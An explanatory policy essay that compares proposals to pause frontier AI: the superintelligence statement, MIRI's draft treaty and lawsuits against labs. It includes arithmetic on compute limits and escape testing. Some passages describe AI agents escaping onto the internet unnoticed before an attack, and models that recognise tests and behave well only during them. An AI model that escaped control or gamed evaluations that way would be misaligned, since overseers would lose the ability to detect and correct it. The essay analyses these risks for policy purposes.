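Amodei calls a pause infeasible. An international pause would depend heavily on verification, and inspectors could check declared chips far more easily than hidden ones. Even with perfect inspections, a government would need to know what to stop and when to let it resume.

The main demands differ widely on these questions. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October, and Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI released a draft international agreement in November. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes the newest demand, the nonprofits' lawsuit, and related cases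 that states have brought against OpenAI.

| Demand | What would stop | Who would enforce it | What would allow a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Governments | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Progress towards superintelligence, including unmonitored use of more than about eight top chips of 2024 | An international treaty, backed by force as a last resort | No test; they hope that people with enhanced intelligence could solve the problem |
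| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research leading towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
| The nonprofits' lawsuit | Any system more capable than a company's best at the time of filing, and AI-run research into such systems | A California judge | No condition reported |
| Florida's motion | New OpenAI models | A Florida judge | Outside oversight |
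| Eight states' lawsuits | Self-improving OpenAI models | Judges in several states | OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values |

The statement has a clear goal but does not specify what laboratories must do now. A laboratory can say that its next model will fall short of superintelligence, and the statement provides no way to disprove this before training. The first condition for lifting the ban, "broad consensus," also needs a definition. Researchers as eminent as LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether there is a serious danger. Even if the condition meant agreement among nine in ten researchers, someone would have to choose which researchers to poll.

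Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept any test result from a model built with current methods, because they think those methods cannot give an AI reliable goals. They would consider AI safe enough only if a different and much better science existed. Their demand follows from their view of the danger, but it is a prohibition rather than a pause, and a government that doubted their view would have little reason to adopt it.

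*MIRI's draft* is the most exact about what stops. Its limit is about three times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3, and one five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a hidden group of 16 would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

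or about five years, to reach the limit. So the draft specifies the start of the halt well. Its condition for ending the halt, that development can go on without the risk of catastrophe, describes the result everyone wants and leaves open how they would know they had it.

*The lawsuit* could take effect soonest, if a judge agreed. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want an injunction barring each of the five defendants from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on 12 November, the date of filing. It would be hard to judge whether a model that was better at mathematics but worse at writing was "more capable". Because each company would have its own limit, the leader would also keep its lead over the other four while the order lasted. Microsoft is not a defendant and could continue,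 as could every laboratory in China.

Phil Aroneanu, who directs one of the plaintiff groups, comes closest to stating a condition for resuming development. In Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, he calls for a freeze "until the technology is under control and the American people have a say". California law lets a judge change or lift an injunction when the facts have materially changed, so in practice a company would have to return to court and show that its models were under control. This puts the burden of proof on the companies, as supporters of a pause want, but a judge would set the standard.

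The judge may decline to decide the nonprofits' case. It is an unfair-competition case, and California judges can decline those that would require them to set complex economic policy. OpenAI made a similar argument when a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company demonstrated proper safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

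The conditions for ending a pause can be concrete. In a 2023 class action over OpenAI's use of personal data, described in Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, the plaintiffs sought a temporary freeze on commercial access and development until OpenAI had set up an independent council to approve uses, put cybersecurity and transparency measures in place, and created a compensation fund. A court could check each of these conditions, but a company could meet nearly all of them without knowing whether its next model would try to escape.

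A measured condition would be more to the point, though expensive to meet. Suppose a regulator allows training to resume when an assessor is 95 percent confident that agents escape less than once in 1,000 attempts. She needs about 3,000 attempts without a single escape, because

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If as many as one in 1,000 agents escaped, a laboratory running 20,000 at once could have up to 20 escapes. To support a limit of one in a million, a tester would need about three million attempts without an escape. The result would also mean little if the models recognised the test and behaved well only during it.

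A pause can therefore have a definite start, and it can end on a set date or when developers meet a measurable standard for a known danger, such as a model escaping. Nobody has specified how to end a pause that lasts until AI is *safe*. This gap is serious because opponents fear that a temporary halt will become permanent without anyone choosing it. Supporters could partly close the gap by setting an end date and requiring a new vote to extend the pause, but they would then have to accept that training might resume before anyone had shown it was safe.

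### 5. The public is entitled to decide

In 2025, Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four (Scripps News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*). Most of the people who would suffer never agreed to take that chance, and they might not be compensated. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits' complaint cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that may do more damage than it could pay for usually needs somebody's permission. This argument would hold even if most people favoured going faster.

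The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

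CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted it stopped completely. Most thought the country needed AI to compete and could expect medical and scientific breakthroughs from it.

Critics of such polls object that the answers depend on the wording, and these two surveys support that objection. In the Associated Press question, people who want a permanent ban and people who want slightly slower progress both have to answer "too fast". Slightly under half of those respondents thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China, yet CBS found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China does. People also mean different things by "AI". A Minnesota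 truck driver interviewed about the Associated Press poll worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, which a halt to training frontier language models might do little to prevent.

Wording is unlikely to explain the whole result, since eight times as many people answered "too fast" as "too slow". The polls are good evidence that Americans want more restraint, but not that they want a pause, because neither result shows what people think of halting only the most advanced training runs while existing products carry on. If anything, the CBS results suggest support for pacing.

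Someone also has to exercise the right to decide. According to Athrappully, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, finds it "inherently problematic" to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path, and wants individuals to direct AI towards their own goals. The plaintiffs also say they want to take power from a few people, the heads of the big technology companies, but their lawsuit would let a single judge in San Francisco decide. They can answer that judges enforce laws passed by elected legislators, though the legislators who wrote California's unfair-competition law were not thinking of superintelligence. Congress, which Democrats won control of in November, has a better claim to decide, but it represents only Americans, and people everywhere else would share the risk.

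### Pausing now and being ready to pause

A government is ready to pause if it has the legal power to stop a training run, a list of events that would make it do so, and inspectors who could confirm that the run had stopped. These preparations don't slow anyone down until something goes wrong. The laboratory employees asked for roughly this in July. Anthropic takes a similar position in the report quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that slowing down would likely be a good thing if there were an effective way to do it.

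Much of the evidence supports only this kind of readiness. Voluntary pledges have failed, which is a reason to pass a law, and the polls show support for the government keeping control. Because there are no agreed conditions for restarting, there is reason to write them before stopping.

Supporters of an immediate pause can point to the weeks in which OpenAI didn't understand what its agents were doing, since a trigger for pausing is useful only if someone notices that it has been met. The model behind the attack was meant for internal research, so a rule that applied only at release would not have helped. The decline in written reasoning adds some urgency, because researchers may learn more from today's models than from later ones that reveal less. These points support a fairly narrow halt to the reinforcement learning of agents that can run code and use tools, more than a halt to all training.

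But the same incident shows how readiness could have worked. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and getting online. If the law had required the company to stop similar runs and tell a regulator as soon as it first saw this behavior, the attack might not have happened. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The case for an immediate pause is stronger if the next warning is likely to go unnoticed.
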